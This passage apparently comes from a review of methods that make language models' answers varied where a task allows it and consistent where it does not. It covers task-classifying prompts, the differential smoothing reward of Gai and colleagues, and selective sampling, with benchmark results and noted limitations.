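To check their definitions, Jain and colleagues asked 22 people whether pairs of answers were meaningfully different. Ratings from AI judges given the task type had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from people who hadn't seen the definitions, compared with about 0.8 for embedding distance. The study covered only 105 pairs and left out mathematics because the annotators lacked the background.

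### Narrow on some prompts and broad on others

A single model can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Jain and colleagues had models classify each request, then ask for the kind of variation that suited it. The instruction for a story was to change elements such as tone, genre or point of view, while for a mathematics problem it was to find another way to reach the one correct answer.

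The researchers tested five models on 344 prompts, with five answers to each. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity produced about two different answers on average. With the selective method, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave only one. On mathematics problems, the selective method produced two or three distinct strategies, whereas general requests for diversity didn't vary the strategy. The method also increased variety on open-ended tasks, with little loss of quality as measured by checklists written for each prompt.

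The method depends on the model classifying the task correctly. The commercial models identified the task type about 85% of the time, but the open-weight models did so only about 50% of the time, and their quality fell more noticeably as variety rose. None of the eight types covers requests that a model should refuse. If a model classed a question about a dangerous dose as a request for advice, the method would prompt it for different perspectives, even though the reply should be the same every time in Dhingra's safety context. Prompting also can't bring back answers that training has made the model unable to give.

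Training can be selective too. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) first looked at why some researchers report gains from raising entropy and others from lowering it. Rewarding unlikely answers helped on Countdown, a number game with many valid solutions, but hurt on MATH500, whose problems have few. Favouring likely answers had the opposite effects. Whether to raise or lower entropy therefore depends on how many correct solutions a task has.

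Their own method treats correct and incorrect answers differently. If a correct answer y normally earns a reward of 1, it now earns

$$r(y)=1-\gamma\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y),$$

so unlikely correct answers earn more. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal model gives each correct answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}$. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution four times as often as another. Ordinary rewards would keep that ratio at 4 to 1, while γ = β/2 would reduce it to 2 to 1. In practice, the method also lowers the reward for wrong answers, especially unlikely ones, to move probability away from mistakes.

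Gai and colleagues tested the method on five small models. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k over ordinary GRPO, by up to 6.7% on AIME problems. They also give a proof that it can match or beat a general entropy bonus on both correctness and variety, though the printed inequality for variety is reversed under their definition, presumably by mistake. The results count against the idea that a developer must choose between reliability and variety. But the method needs a checker to separate correct answers from wrong ones, so it doesn't directly apply to political questions or advice.

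Jain and colleagues made a similar change for tasks without a checker. They took a training method that rewards quality and variety together and replaced its general measure of variety with their task-specific judges. In preliminary experiments, the modified method increased variety where they wanted it and could also suppress it where they didn't. Dierking and colleagues' experiments with stance targets provide similar evidence.

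Being selective within a single answer may be harder. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested power sampling only at positions that a classifier had flagged. On 120 AIME problems, pass@1 stayed at about 10%, but pass@16 fell from 30.0% to 24.2%. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) instead runs two samplers in parallel, one that explores using a flatter distribution and one that uses a sharper distribution, and they periodically swap answers. The sharp sampler can then work on a promising answer that it probably wouldn't have reached alone.

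A reply to the question about chronic pain needs to vary the treatment options while keeping the dose limits consistent. A method that assigns each prompt a single type might offer everyone the same treatment if it classed the question as factual, or vary the dose limits as well if it classed the question as a request for advice.
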